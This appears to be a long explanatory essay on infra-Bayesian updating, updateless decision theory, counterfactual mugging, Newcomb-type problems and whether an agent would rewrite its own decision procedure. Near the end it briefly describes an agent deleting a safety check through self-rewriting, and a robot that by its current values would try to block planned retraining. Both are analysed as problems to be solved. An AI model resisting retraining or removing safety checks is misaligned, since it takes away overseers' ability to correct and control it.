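| Payoff if the marble had been yellow | Updated weights of red and blue | Updated constant | Value of betting on red | Value of betting on blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
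| 0 | 1 and 3x | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 and x | 2/3 − x | 1/3 | 2/3 |

If yellow would have paid nothing, the agent bets on red. If yellow would have paid 1, it bets on blue, because a shortage of blue marbles would have meant more yellow ones. Both choices match the preferences it had before it learned anything. The agent has the same evidence and the same remaining payoffs in both cases, but its updated infradistributions differ.

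The factor S, by which the agent divides, is also different in the two rows, at 1/3 in the first and 1 in the second, although the observation is the same. S is the lowest probability that any member of the set gives to E when the agent would have received nothing outside E, and the highest when it would have received the maximum. S therefore can't be the agent's probability for E. Nor do its values for "not yellow" and "yellow" add up to 1, since they total 1/3 if the ruled-out event always pays 0 and 5/3 if it always pays 1. Infra-Bayesians interpret S as how much is at stake inside E, given what happens elsewhere.

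This reading matters when the agent has several hypotheses, each an infradistribution with a prior weight. Murphy picks the worst pair within each hypothesis but can't change the weights. A theorem lets the agent update the mixture by updating each hypothesis separately, multiplying its prior weight by its value of S, and dividing the resulting weights by their total so that they add up to 1. If every hypothesis is a single distribution, S is the ordinary probability of the observation and the theorem reduces to Bayes' theorem.

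For example, suppose the agent gives equal weight to Ellsberg's urn as described and to an urn known to contain 30 marbles of each colour. For the known urn, S is 2/3 whatever yellow would have paid. When the agent learns "not yellow", the weight of the ambiguous urn falls to 1/3 if yellow would have paid 0, and rises to 3/5 if yellow would have paid 1. I find it hard to regard these weights as degrees of belief, since they depend on a bet the agent can no longer win. Some critics object that the update mixes belief with value.

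S can also be 0, and then the update fails. Suppose we add to the coin example a third environment in which the coin always lands tails and the agent earns nothing. The agent's guarantee is now 0 whatever it plans to do. After the coin shows heads, the infra-Bayesian set still contains the third environment, as a pair with no weight on heads and a constant of 0, whereas a Bayesian would rule it out. Murphy can always choose that pair, so S is 0 and the formula divides 0 by 0.

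The agent does better if it treats the third environment as a separate hypothesis with its own prior weight. That hypothesis then has S = 0, so it drops out of the mixture when heads appears, and the agent continues with COPY and REVERSE HEADS as before. An infra-Bayesian agent's behaviour therefore depends heavily on which uncertainties its designer puts inside a set and which in the weights between sets.

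### Two earlier rules from economics

Kosoy has said that a 1993 economics paper by Gilboa and Schmeidler already contained the correct update. The paper describes the agent's beliefs by its ranking of actions rather than by a-measures. Under its rule, the agent fixes some option h. After learning E, it prefers f to f′ exactly when it previously preferred "f inside E and h outside" to "f′ inside E and h outside". If h gives the payoff the agent would have received outside E, this produces the same ranking as the infra-Bayesian formula. Kosoy considers the main novelty of infra-Bayesianism to be its combination of imprecise probability with reinforcement learning theory, rather than the update.

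The equivalence depends on that choice of h, and Gilboa and Schmeidler were interested in another one. *Conditional preferences and updating* (Wang, 2003) explains that they asked which choices of h leave the agent with the same type of preferences as before. They answered this for Choquet expected utility, a model that is related to the worst-case rule but replaces probabilities with weights that need not add up. For such an agent, h must give either the highest or the lowest possible payoff outside E. *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* notes that the highest payoff corresponds to a pessimistic attitude, since an agent that learns E then acts as if it had just missed the best prize. For a regular class of credal sets, choosing the highest payoff amounts to maximum-likelihood updating. In the urn example, if yellow would have paid 1, the updated values of red and blue are 1/3 and 2/3,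 which are their probabilities under the distribution with no yellow marbles, the one that made "not yellow" most likely.

An agent that uses the same h in every problem will sometimes break its plans. If it always assumes the highest payoff, it bets on blue whenever it learns that the marble isn't yellow, even when yellow would have paid nothing and it had planned to bet on red. Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, point out that maximum-likelihood updating and member-by-member updating each always reverse at least one of the two Ellsberg choices in this way.

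Their own solution keeps ordinary probability distributions and adds no constants. After an observation, the agent conditions some of the distributions in its set and drops the rest. Which ones it keeps depends on its plan and the options it had.

They illustrate this with an urn of 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the rest red or yellow. The distributions in the agent's set give red a probability between 1/4 and 5/12. If the agent learns that the drawn ball isn't yellow and conditions every distribution on this, the probability of black ranges from 4/9 to 4/7. When yellow pays nothing, the agent planned to bet on black, and it can follow that plan if it keeps only the distributions that now give black a probability of at least 1/2. When yellow pays 1, it planned to bet on red, and it must keep only those that now give black at most 1/2.

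The agent could satisfy both requirements with the single distribution that gives black exactly 1/2. Hanany and Klibanoff rule this out by adding an option that pays 19/36 on both black and red. The plans stay the same, but the agent now has to keep only distributions that give black at least 19/36 in one problem and at most 17/36 in the other. No distribution meets both conditions, so the agent can't use the same updated set for both problems.

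They also give a general test, which uses the distributions the agent has kept under which its plan does worst. The agent will stick to the plan exactly when, under at least one of these worst-case distributions, the plan does at least as well as every available alternative with the same payoffs outside E. They prove that the agent can always pass this test, provided every distribution in the original set gave the observation some positive probability. A largest set that passes also always exists, so the agent doesn't have to give up more of its imprecision than consistency requires.

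Hanany and Klibanoff require only that the chosen plan remain at least as good as the alternatives. They also tried several stronger requirements, including that a strict preference for the plan must not become indifference. They proved that no rule that leaves the agent with a set of ordinary distributions can always meet these stronger requirements. Their counterexample uses the same urn, and all its options pay 1 on yellow.

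| Payoff on black and on red | Lower expectation in advance | Value after learning "not yellow", if the lowest probability of black is p |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 (the plan) | 4/3 | 1 + p |
| 1.5 and 1.5 | 31/24 | 1.5 |
| 3 and 0 | 5/4 | 3p |

Each option pays at least as much on black as on red, so the updated agent evaluates all of them by the distribution that gives black the least probability. If p is below 1/2, the agent switches to the option that pays 1.5 either way. If p is above 1/2, it switches to the one that pays 3 on black. It can keep the plan only if p = 1/2, but then all three options are worth 1.5, so the agent is indifferent between them even though it strictly preferred the plan in advance.

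An infra-Bayesian agent doesn't have this problem. For each distribution, it keeps a constant equal to yellow's contribution to the expected payoff, so the update leaves its raw values at 4/3, 31/24 and 5/4. It also meets the other requirements that Hanany and Klibanoff proved impossible, such as preserving the order of the options it rejected. Their theorem doesn't apply to it, because a set of pairs with different constants isn't a set of probability distributions.

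The extra consistency lets an infra-Bayesian agent wait until it sees heads to decide what to say on heads, as long as it knows what it would have said on tails. Hanany and Klibanoff's rule requires the agent to find an optimal plan before it can decide which distributions to keep. They argue that only reversals of the plan itself can do harm, since the agent was never going to carry out the options it had rejected. I think they are right about an agent that has already worked out its plan.

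### A bad choice on the other branch

That condition is hard to meet. The constants of 0.5 and 0.25 in the coin example depend on the assumption that the agent would have said "tails" if the coin had landed tails. In a long problem, the agent would have to know what it would have done in every situation that didn't arise. The theory's developers treat this knowledge as an ideal that real agents don't attain.

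Diffractor and Vanessa note that the update still gives the right answer on heads even if the agent is mistakenly committed to saying "heads" on tails. The raw constants are then 0 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, so saying "heads" on heads guarantees 0.25 over the whole problem, while saying "tails" guarantees 0.

Now suppose nothing binds the agent, but it expects to say "heads" whichever way the coin lands. If the coin lands heads, it reasons as above and says "heads". If the coin lands tails, the raw constants from the other branch are 0.5 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS. Saying "tails" is then worth 1 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "heads" is worth 0.5 and 0.25. Both answers guarantee 0.25, so the agent has no reason to switch. Always saying "heads" guarantees only 0.25, but changing the answer on a single branch doesn't raise that guarantee. The agent would have to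 change both answers to get the 0.5 that always saying "tails" guarantees.

With these payoffs, the agent is indifferent on tails, so it might still switch from "heads" to "tails" there by chance. Lowering the REVERSE HEADS payoff for saying "tails" on tails from 0.5 to 0.4 removes that indifference. If the agent starts from "heads" on both branches, switching only on tails now lowers its guarantee from 0.25 to 0.2, and switching only on heads lowers it to 0. Always saying "tails" still guarantees 0.5.

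Randomizing doesn't solve the problem either. With the altered payoffs, suppose the agent expects to say "heads" if the coin lands tails. Its best choice if the coin lands heads is then to say "heads" with probability 0.75, which guarantees 0.375. Changing its choice on only one branch would make it worse off, even though the best plan guarantees 0.6. Under that plan, the agent says "tails" if the coin lands tails, and says "heads" with a probability of only 0.2 if it lands heads.

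A precise agent can't get stuck like this, because its expected utility is a sum with a separate term for each branch. Its best choice on heads is therefore the same whatever it does on tails. For a worst-case agent, the branches are linked because Murphy chooses one environment for the whole problem. The agent's later selves share a payoff but can't communicate, so each may be making the best reply to the other's choice even though both would gain if they changed together.

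The consistency result therefore guarantees only that the agent's later self ranks the ways of continuing as its earlier self would, with the rest of the policy held fixed. If the agent starts with the best overall policy, no later self has a reason to depart from it, since changing the policy on a single branch can't produce a better one. Hanany and Klibanoff assume that their agent starts with such a policy. An infra-Bayesian agent that decides branch by branch isn't guaranteed to do so, and to be sure of finding the best policy it has to compare whole policies at least once.

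## What changes when the agent chooses a whole policy once instead of updating?

An updateless agent ranks whole policies once, by its original beliefs, and uses an observation only to find which part of the best policy applies. Because it compares policies that differ in several answers at once, it can't get stuck on a bad combination of answers the way an infra-Bayesian agent that decides branch by branch can.

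### Ranking policies by the original prior

Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* treats an AI as a program S that receives its memories and sensory data as input and returns an output. The AI cares about how certain other programs run. One may describe the physical universe, and some call S as a subroutine. For each output it could return on the present input, the AI estimates how these programs would run, and it chooses the output with the highest expected utility under its original probabilities. If a program never calls S with this input and doesn't otherwise depend on the choice, it adds the same amount to the expected utility of every option, so the AI can ignore it. A Bayesian would set that program's probability to 0 and rescale the others, but this AI doesn't need to.

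The AI still responds to evidence. Dai gives the example of an urn with five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the AI states a probability for red, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that appears. Its best policy is to state the proportion of red among the remaining balls, which is 1/2 at first and 4/9 after one red ball. A Bayesian would give the same answers, but the AI finds them by comparing the average scores of different rules for turning past draws into predictions.

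In this first version, the AI chooses an output for one input at a time. According to LessWrong, Dai later noticed that this can leave the AI unable to coordinate with itself. Suppose two copies receive the inputs 1 and 2, and they win a prize only if one answers A and the other answers B. A copy that considers only its own input has no more reason to answer A than B, and since both copies run the same program, they may well give the same answer. Dai's revised version chooses a complete mapping from inputs to outputs, so it can choose one that wins, such as "A on 1, B on 2".

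McAllister writes the revised rule as

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) U(E),

where f is a mapping from inputs to outputs, M(f, E) is the probability of history E if the agent implements f, and U(E) is the utility of that history. A worst-case agent has a set of functions M and uses the smallest value of this sum. Because M depends on the whole mapping, the rule can handle worlds that contain copies of the agent or accurate predictors of it. To calculate M, however, the agent has to assign probabilities to the logical consequences of its own program's behaviour. Dai assumes a "mathematical intuition" that supplies these probabilities and leaves its workings as an open problem.

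### Counterfactual mugging

The standard test case for updateless choice is counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov introduced in March 2009, according to the *Timeline of decision theory*. Omega, an imaginary predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $10,000 only if Omega predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. The agent knows these rules, and the coin has landed heads.

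An agent that updates on heads compares losing $100 with losing nothing, and refuses to pay. Before the toss, the policy of paying was worth 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 10,000 = $4,950, while refusing was worth nothing. The agent's preference reverses even if it has a single prior and updates it by Bayes' rule. Such an agent keeps to its plans in ordinary problems because its action on one branch doesn't affect its payoff on another, but here the payoff on tails depends on Omega's prediction of what the agent would do on heads. According to LessWrong, the two most common decision theories, causal and evidential, both refuse on heads, although both would have agreed to pay if asked beforehand. Causal decision theory values an action by what it causes, and evidential decision theory values it by the expected utility conditional on taking it.

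An updateless agent pays, even if Omega's predictions are only slightly better than chance. If Omega predicts correctly with probability a, paying is worth 5,000a − 50 and refusing is worth 5,000(1 − a), so paying is better whenever a is above 0.505.

Now suppose Omega predicts perfectly, but the agent has only a credal set for the coin's bias. If heads has probability p, paying has expected value 10,000 − 10,100p, so Murphy picks the highest p in the set.

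| Probability of heads in the set | Lower expectation of paying | Lower expectation of refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $4,950 | $0 | pay |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | $3,940 | $0 | pay |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | $910 | $0 | pay |
| 0 to 1 | −$100 | $0 | refuse |

The agent pays as long as the highest probability of heads in its set is below 100/101, or about 0.99. If it knows nothing about the coin, it refuses, but it would also have refused before the toss, so it is cautious rather than inconsistent. An agent that updates each distribution separately refuses in every row, because paying is a pure loss under each distribution once it is conditioned on heads. In the example with COPY and REVERSE HEADS, the agent changed its mind only because Murphy could choose again. In counterfactual mugging, updating any single distribution would be enough to cause the reversal.

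Imprecision about the predictor works differently. Suppose the coin is fair but Omega's accuracy could be anything from 0.4 to 1. Murphy picks an accuracy of 0.4 if the agent pays, which leaves it an expected $1,950, and an accuracy of 1 if it refuses, which leaves it nothing. The worst-case agent therefore pays. A precise agent that put the accuracy at 0.4 would refuse, because it would expect $3,000 from refusing.

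Choosing a whole plan at once is useful only if the agent considers how the plan affects predictions of its behavior. Schwarz's *More on dynamic consistency in CDT* describes a game in which planning ahead makes a causal decision theorist worse off. An opaque box contains $100 if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and a transparent box is empty. The agent can take one box, take both, or toss a coin to decide. The agent then bets on whether the prediction was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

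If a causal decision theorist makes these choices one at a time, it can take one box, bet that the prediction was right, and collect $125. If it has to choose a single plan for both stages, it can't settle on this one, because once it expects to take one box, it treats the prediction as fixed, and taking both boxes while betting that the prediction was wrong would earn $175. The only plan it can settle on is to toss the coin and bet that the prediction was wrong, which is worth $75 on average. An updateless agent evaluates each plan together with the prediction the plan would produce, so it chooses the plan worth $125.

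### Resolute choice

The philosopher Edward McClennen defended keeping to one's plans in his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, long before updateless decision theory. His resolute chooser adopts the best plan and carries it out, even at points where it would choose differently if it faced the remaining decision afresh, so it gives up separability, as an updateless agent does. McClennen justifies this on pragmatic grounds, arguing that an agent that abandons its plans, or has to plan around its own future reversals, does worse by its own standards than one that can rely on itself to follow through.

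A resolute chooser can still update its beliefs in the ordinary way. On heads, it knows that it can't get the $10,000, and it pays because it resolved to. An updateless agent doesn't need a resolution, because the ranking it acts on hasn't changed. *Another attempt to explain UDT* describes the agent as acting as if there were no fact of the matter about which of its possible situations it is in, so both results of the toss keep their original weight. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* gives an account closer to McClennen's. It attributes the willingness to pay to a separate consideration, something like cooperation with one's past self, and argues that this makes the same recommendations easier to accept.

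The two justifications can lead to different behaviour if the agent first hears of Omega's game after the coin has landed. A resolute chooser then has no earlier plan to keep. An updateless agent is supposed to act as if it had already made every commitment it would have wanted to make, including those it never considered, so it pays.

A defender of updating can reply that the agent who refuses loses only because it had no chance to bind itself. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004) argue that if a decision rule leads to disaster only when the agent is unable to bind itself, the disaster doesn't count against the rule. Meacham (2009) argues in *Binding and Its Consequences* that this principle has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory and that we should reject it. Even if the principle is right, it does little to defend a decision rule for a machine that can rewrite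 its own code, because such a machine can bind itself.

### Carrying out the policy by updating

An updateless agent can store its chosen policy as a table and look up each action, but in a long problem the table would be enormous. With the infra-Bayesian update, the agent can instead compute each action when it needs it. It doesn't have to evaluate the whole problem again, because the constants summarize the ruled-out branches.

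Suppose the agent's set for the coin contains the probabilities of heads from 0.4 to 0.6, and the coin lands heads. We only need to check the two ends of the range. If heads had probability 0.4, paying would cost 0.4 × 100 = $40 and the off-branch value would be 0.6 × 10,000 = $6,000, so the raw value of paying would be $5,960. If heads had probability 0.6, paying would cost $60 and the off-branch value would be $4,000, for a raw value of $3,940. Refusing has an off-branch value of 0 in both cases. The agent therefore pays, which guarantees it $3,940, the same figure it calculated before the toss.

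The off-branch value here depends on the action the agent chooses, so it doesn't cancel even when the set contains only one distribution. An infra-Bayesian agent with a single prior therefore pays Omega, while a Bayesian agent that conditions on heads and ignores the other branch does not.

As before, the constants must come from the policy the agent chose, because the agent can use the update to carry out the best policy but not to find it. The constants are easy to get in counterfactual mugging, because the agent has nothing to decide on tails.

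Suppose the agent holds a set of environments, each of which may react to the agent's whole policy as well as to its actions. Kosoy and Appel proved that the policies with the highest worst-case expected utility over this set are exactly the ones that the corresponding infra-Bayesian agent ranks highest. If the set contains only one environment, that agent makes the same choice as Dai's updateless agent.

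The theorem requires that changing what the policy does in the very distant future has little effect on the present. A repeated game can meet this condition if Omega fills a box only when it predicts that the agent will take a single box in each of the next 100 rounds, but not if Omega requires the agent to do so forever, because changing what the policy does a million rounds from now would then affect today's box.

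### Belief functions and the Nirvana device

The theory represents such problems with a belief function, which assigns each policy a set of a-measures over histories. In counterfactual mugging with a fair coin, the set for paying contains a distribution that puts half its weight on "heads, lose $100" and half on "tails, win $10,000". The set for refusing contains one in which the agent wins nothing however the coin lands. The full definition also covers partial policies, which leave some situations undecided, but the sets for complete policies determine the sets for partial ones.

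Reinforcement learning normally uses a simpler kind of environment, which reacts to the agent's actions but has no access to its policy. To describe a predictor in these terms, Kosoy and Appel replace one policy-dependent environment with many ordinary ones. Each has a built-in prediction of the agent's policy and behaves as if that prediction were correct. If the agent ever contradicts the prediction, it goes to Nirvana, an imaginary state with a very high reward. Murphy wants the agent to do badly, so he avoids environments in which it might reach Nirvana and picks the one with the correct prediction.

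The table below shows how this works for counterfactual mugging with a fair coin, if Nirvana is worth N dollars.

| Policy | Built-in prediction: the agent pays | Built-in prediction: the agent refuses | Lowest value if N is large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 4,950 | N/2 | 4,950 |
| Refuse | N/2 + 5,000 | 0 | 0 |

The reward doesn't have to be infinite here. If N is 10,000, the same as the best real outcome, a wrong prediction gives a paying agent 5,000, so Murphy still chooses the correct prediction, which gives 4,950. If the probability of heads were 0.4, Murphy would choose the wrong prediction, because it would give the agent 4,000 and the correct one would give 5,960. The agent would still pay, but it would underrate its policy.

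A later paper, *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism*, gives a natural interpretation of Nirvana, which otherwise looks arbitrary. It treats a conflict between the agent's action and the built-in prediction as a logical contradiction. Its measures can total less than 1, and it interprets the missing weight as the probability of a contradiction. The agent suffers no loss on that weight, so a contradiction counts as the best possible outcome. If winning $10,000 is a loss of 0 and losing $100 is a loss of 1, paying Omega has a worst-case expected loss of 0.5, compared with about 0.99 for refusing.

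### Causal, pseudocausal and acausal hypotheses

The Nirvana device works only if an agent that Omega has mispredicted gets a chance to contradict the prediction. Kosoy and Appel therefore distinguish three classes of hypothesis. In a causal hypothesis, every a-measure comes from an environment that reacts only to the agent's actions and may include Nirvana.

A pseudocausal hypothesis doesn't include Nirvana. If an a-measure belongs to its set for one policy, and every history given weight by that a-measure is also compatible with a second policy, then the a-measure must belong to the set for the second policy too. This means that if Murphy can use a distribution against one policy, he can also use it against any policy that differs only in situations that never arise under that distribution. An acausal hypothesis also leaves out Nirvana, but doesn't have to meet this condition. Adding Nirvana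 in the right places turns any pseudocausal hypothesis into a causal one, and removing it again recovers the original.

| Problem | Best policy | Class of hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | take only the opaque box | pseudocausal |
| Counterfactual mugging | pay | pseudocausal |
| XOR blackmail | refuse to pay | pseudocausal |
| Transparent Newcomb, predictor sometimes errs | leave the $1,000 if the other box is full | pseudocausal |
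| Transparent Newcomb, perfect predictor | leave the $1,000 if the other box is full | acausal |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, perfect predictor | pay on reaching town | acausal |

In Newcomb's problem, a transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds $1 million if Omega predicted that the agent would take only the opaque box. The agent's choice would immediately contradict a wrong built-in prediction, so Murphy has to predict correctly. The agent therefore compares $1 million for taking only the opaque box with $1,000 for taking both.

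XOR blackmail involves a house with a 1 percent chance of a termite infestation that would cause $1 million in damage. A blackmailer who knows whether there are termites, and who can predict the agent, sends a letter demanding $1,000. The letter says that either there are no termites and the agent will pay, or there are termites and it won't. The blackmailer sends the letter only when this is true. An agent that pays receives the letter whenever there are no termites, so its expected loss is 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $10,990. An agent that refuses loses only the $10,000 that the termites cost on average. Evidential decision theory recommends paying, because paying is evidence that there are no termites. The infra-Bayesian agent refuses, as causal decision theory recommends.

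In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent sees the contents of both boxes before it chooses. Omega puts $1 million in the second box only if it predicts that the agent, on seeing that box full, would take only that box. An agent that would do so, but would take both boxes if the second were empty, should win $1 million. But Murphy can make Omega predict that the agent would take both boxes in either case. The second box is then empty, so the agent takes both and gets $1,000. Because it never sees a full box, its actions never contradict the prediction. *Formalizing Newcombian Problems* calculates a worst-case loss of 0.999 both for this agent and for one that always takes both boxes, although their losses against a real perfect predictor would be 0 and 0.999 respectively.

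The device can still work when the second box is transparent, as another version of the problem shows. Suppose Omega leaves that box empty only if it predicts that the agent would take both boxes on seeing it empty. The best policy is to take only the second box if it's empty and both boxes if it's full, which earns $1,001,000. If Murphy mispredicts this agent, the agent sees an empty box, takes only that box, and contradicts the prediction. The device works only when a false prediction puts the agent in a situation where it can refute the prediction.

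For perfect predictors of the second kind, the agent can use the belief function directly, without translating it into ordinary environments. Kosoy and Appel also describe two ways to make the translation work. Occasional random exploration can give the agent a chance to reach the full box even when the prediction is wrong. Alternatively, the theory can mark the contradiction as possible even though it has probability 0, and require Murphy to avoid it.

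An agent that can represent all these problems correctly may still not recognize which one it faces. The results assume that the right description is already among its hypotheses.

### How large the reward has to be

The gap between theory and practice is clearest in Parfit's hitchhiker. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver will take it to town only if he predicts that it will pay him on arrival. Appel worked through a version in which the driver is right 99 percent of the time. The utilities are 0 for dying, 0.4 for surviving and paying, and 0.5 for surviving without paying. Paying therefore has an expected utility of 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.396, and not paying has an expected utility of 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. With the Nirvana device, the values are as follows:

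| Policy | Built-in prediction: payment | Built-in prediction: no payment | Lowest value if N = 100 | Lowest value if N = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.396 | 0.01N | 0.396 | 0.01 |
| Don't pay | 0.99N | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

When Nirvana is worth 100, Murphy avoids a wrong prediction and the agent values both policies correctly. When it is worth only 1, a 1 percent chance of Nirvana no longer deters Murphy, and the value of paying drops from 0.396 to 0.01. The agent still pays, but only by a small margin. If refusing brought an extra 0.01 of utility in every outcome, the worst-case value of refusing would rise to 0.015 and the agent would refuse, although paying is really worth 0.396.

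Infinite reward removes this problem whenever a mispredicted agent has any chance of reaching town. But it makes the mathematics awkward, because an update that ruled out a branch containing Nirvana would make the constant infinite. Kosoy and Appel later preferred a reward equal to the highest ordinary utility, although this loses some accuracy on problems where a mispredicted agent rarely gets to prove the prediction wrong.

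Repetition can restore some of that accuracy. Suppose that in transparent Newcomb, Omega fills the box 1 percent of the time even for an agent it expects to take both boxes. In a single round, the agent that would take only the full box and the agent that always takes both have the same worst-case loss, about 0.989. In *Formalizing Newcombian Problems*, a contradiction in any round cancels the loss for the entire run. If Murphy mispredicts the agent that would take only the full box in every one of 100 rounds, the chance that this agent never sees a full box is 0.99^100, or about 0.37. Its worst-case average loss falls to roughly that figure, while the loss of the agent that always takes both boxes stays at 0.989.

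### Randomizing against Murphy

The 2020 posts on infra-Bayesianism consider only deterministic policies, but this is less restrictive than it appears, because an agent with a random device can treat the device's reading as another observation and respond to it deterministically. The agent's set must then specify how the reading relates to the rest of the environment, and that relationship determines whether randomizing helps.

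In the example with COPY and REVERSE HEADS, the best randomized plan guarantees 0.625 only if the device's reading is independent of the environment in every distribution in the set. If the set also contains distributions in which the two are correlated, Murphy can use COPY when the device tells the agent to say "tails" on heads, and REVERSE HEADS when it tells the agent to say "heads". The same plan then guarantees only 0.4375, so the agent would do better to ignore the device and always say "tails", which guarantees 0.5.

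Predictors raise the same issue. In Death in Damascus, a traveller chooses between two cities and dies if he goes to the one where Death has predicted he will be. Any choice Death can predict is therefore fatal. Suppose survival is worth 1 and the traveller can pay 0.1 for a coin whose result Death can't foresee. Following the coin is then worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, so he should buy it. "Buy the coin and go where it says" is a deterministic policy, and an infra-Bayesian agent can choose it. If Death can foresee the result, the coin is useless. Schwarz makes the same distinction in his box game, where the predictor foresees the decision to toss a coin but not how it lands.

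Deterministic policies also suit the Nirvana device, because a single action can contradict a prediction that the agent will certainly pay, but not a prediction that it will pay with probability 0.5.

Many programs generate "random" numbers by a fixed calculation from a starting value, so a predictor that has the program and that value can repeat the calculation. A designer who assumes that Murphy can't see the device therefore needs a physical reason for that assumption.

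## Would such an agent leave its own decision procedure unchanged?

A sophisticated chooser, which plans around its own future reversals, never breaks a plan, but it would still gain by rewriting itself. In the discussion of Martín Soto's post *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Wei Dai proposed testing whether an agent that could adopt any decision theory would keep its own. A sophisticated chooser seems to fail this test. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew similarly calls a decision theory self-recommending if it is among the permissible options when someone uses it to choose a decision theory.

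A worst-case agent that chooses whole policies would leave its own decision procedure unchanged under certain demanding conditions.

### The stability argument

In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport treat rewriting the agent's own code as an action that a policy can prescribe. For every policy that includes rewrites, they define an effective policy, which looks the same from outside but leaves the code unchanged. If a policy has a robot alter its own circuits with a soldering iron, then under the effective policy the robot only pretends to use the iron and afterward does whatever the altered robot would have done. Their fairness assumption is that a policy and its effective version always have the same expected utility. They prove that, under this assumption, an updateless agent with a single prior never strictly prefers a policy that includes a rewrite.

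The proof extends to a credal set. Let W(π) be the lower expectation of policy π, and let π* be a policy for which W is highest. Let r be any policy that includes a rewrite, and e(r) its effective version. If r and e(r) have the same expected utility under every distribution in the set, they also have the same minimum, so

W(r) = W(e(r)) ≤ W(π*).

The inequality holds because e(r) was among the policies the agent compared when it chose π*. In the coin example with COPY and REVERSE HEADS, the best policy guarantees 0.625. A successor of any design must give an answer on heads and an answer on tails, so it will follow a policy the agent has already compared, and none of those policies guarantees more than 0.625.

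The agent may still accept a rewrite that leaves its guarantee unchanged. It could harmlessly replace itself with a short program that outputs "tails" on tails and "heads" on heads with probability 0.25. But some rewrites that preserve the guarantee are undesirable. In Ellsberg's urn, a free bet on blue has a lower expectation of 0, the same as no bet, so a worst-case agent might turn itself into a program that always declines the bet, although accepting it can only help. It might also delete a safety check, as long as the deletion didn't lower the minimum. A designer could prevent this by attaching a small utility penalty to rewrites under every distribution. A rewrite that otherwise leaves the guarantee unchanged would then lower it by the size of the penalty, so the agent would strictly prefer to stay as it is.

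The same argument applies to any rule that ranks whole policies by a number. For example, an agent that chose the policy with the highest expected utility under its most favorable distribution would also approve of its own rule. Stability therefore removes one objection to the worst-case rule, but it is not evidence that the rule is good.

### What the argument assumes

The argument assumes that the agent found its policy by an exact search and that thinking uses no time or resources. It also assumes that the environment responds only to the agent's behavior, that the agent's hypotheses and utility function stay fixed, and that the agent can tell what a successor would do.

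An agent that decides branch by branch may miss the best policy and so have a reason to rewrite its decision procedure. The infra-Bayesian agent that was stuck saying "heads" on both faces of the coin, for example, could double its guarantee with a rewrite that changed both answers at once.

Demski and colleagues describe a similar trap for Dai's original theory, which also chooses one action at a time. An agent presses a red or a green button, forgets which one it pressed, and chooses again, knowing that this is its second try. It wins $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is less than a 1/3 chance that it pressed green before, it presses red. The researchers can prove that such an agent won't rewrite itself if they assume that it never meets a trap like this, but they find the proof unsatisfying because it comes close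 to assuming that the agent's decisions are good.

Exact search also takes time. An agent that has to prepare a yes or a no for each of 20 possible observations has about a million policies to compare. Suppose that comparing policies in the coin example reduced the agent's payoff by 0.2 in every outcome. The agent would then get 0.425, while a program that always said "tails" would guarantee 0.5 without comparing policies. The agent can discover this by evaluating that one policy, and it would benefit from replacing its whole decision procedure with that program.

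The fairness assumption rules out environments in which payoffs depend on the agent's code, such as one where Omega punishes a particular algorithm. A worst-case agent is especially sensitive to unfair possibilities. Suppose its set includes versions of COPY and REVERSE HEADS in which an inspector takes 0.2 from any agent whose code contains a credal set. Murphy picks one of those versions, so the guarantee drops from 0.625 to 0.425, and the agent gains 0.2 by turning itself into a lookup table that behaves the same way. A precise agent that assigned a probability of one in a thousand to an inspector who penalized precise agents would gain only 0.0002 from the same change. The worst-case agent's incentive disappears, however, if its set also includes inspectors who penalize lookup tables and every other design, because Murphy can then choose one who penalizes whatever the agent has become.

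The agent also has to take into account the predictions that a policy would bring about. The causal decision theorist in Schwarz's box game didn't, and it did worse when it had to choose a whole plan. Schwarz concludes that this agent shouldn't bind its later choices even if it could, so choosing whole plans doesn't make it stable.

A change in the agent's values would give it another motive to rewrite its decision procedure. If a robot that values clean floors learns that engineers plan to retrain it to save electricity, it can expect to stop following its cleaning policy, so by its current values it should try to block the retraining. Demski and colleagues hope that a theory of trust will eventually cover this relationship too, and explain when an AI would be content to let humans modify it or shut it down.

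### Trusting a successor that the agent can't predict

An updateless agent that settles its whole policy in one computation leaves its later self nothing to decide, so it never has to trust that self. This is why Demski and colleagues regard their simplest theorem as unrealistic. A powerful agent can't work out all its responses in advance and will have to do some new thinking later.

They adopt the Vingean Principle, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff proposed in 2013. It requires a theorem about self-trust to allow for an agent that can't predict its successor's choices and has to rely on general facts about how the successor reasons. Researchers call such theorems tiling results because a property that each version of the agent passes on to the next repeats like a tile across a floor.

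In 2013, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied agents that act only on what they can prove. Such an agent could approve a successor with the same axioms if it could prove that everything those axioms imply is true. Löb's theorem prevents this. It says that if a system of axioms strong enough for arithmetic proves "if S is provable, then S is true", the system also proves S. A consistent agent therefore can't prove this conditional for every statement S, so it can't certify all its successor's future proofs in advance. It could approve a successor with weaker axioms, but that successor could only approve one with weaker axioms still. Stuart Armstrong observed the same year that the theorem doesn't apply to probabilistic reasoning, and Demski and colleagues build on his observation.

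Their most realistic theorem concerns an agent that chooses one action at a time, knowing that its later self will follow the same rule but not what that self will do. To prove that this agent doesn't want to rewrite itself, they assume that each rewrite changes a single response and can't force further rewrites. They also assume that the agent values its later self's choice at least as highly as if it had already found the best choice. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is.

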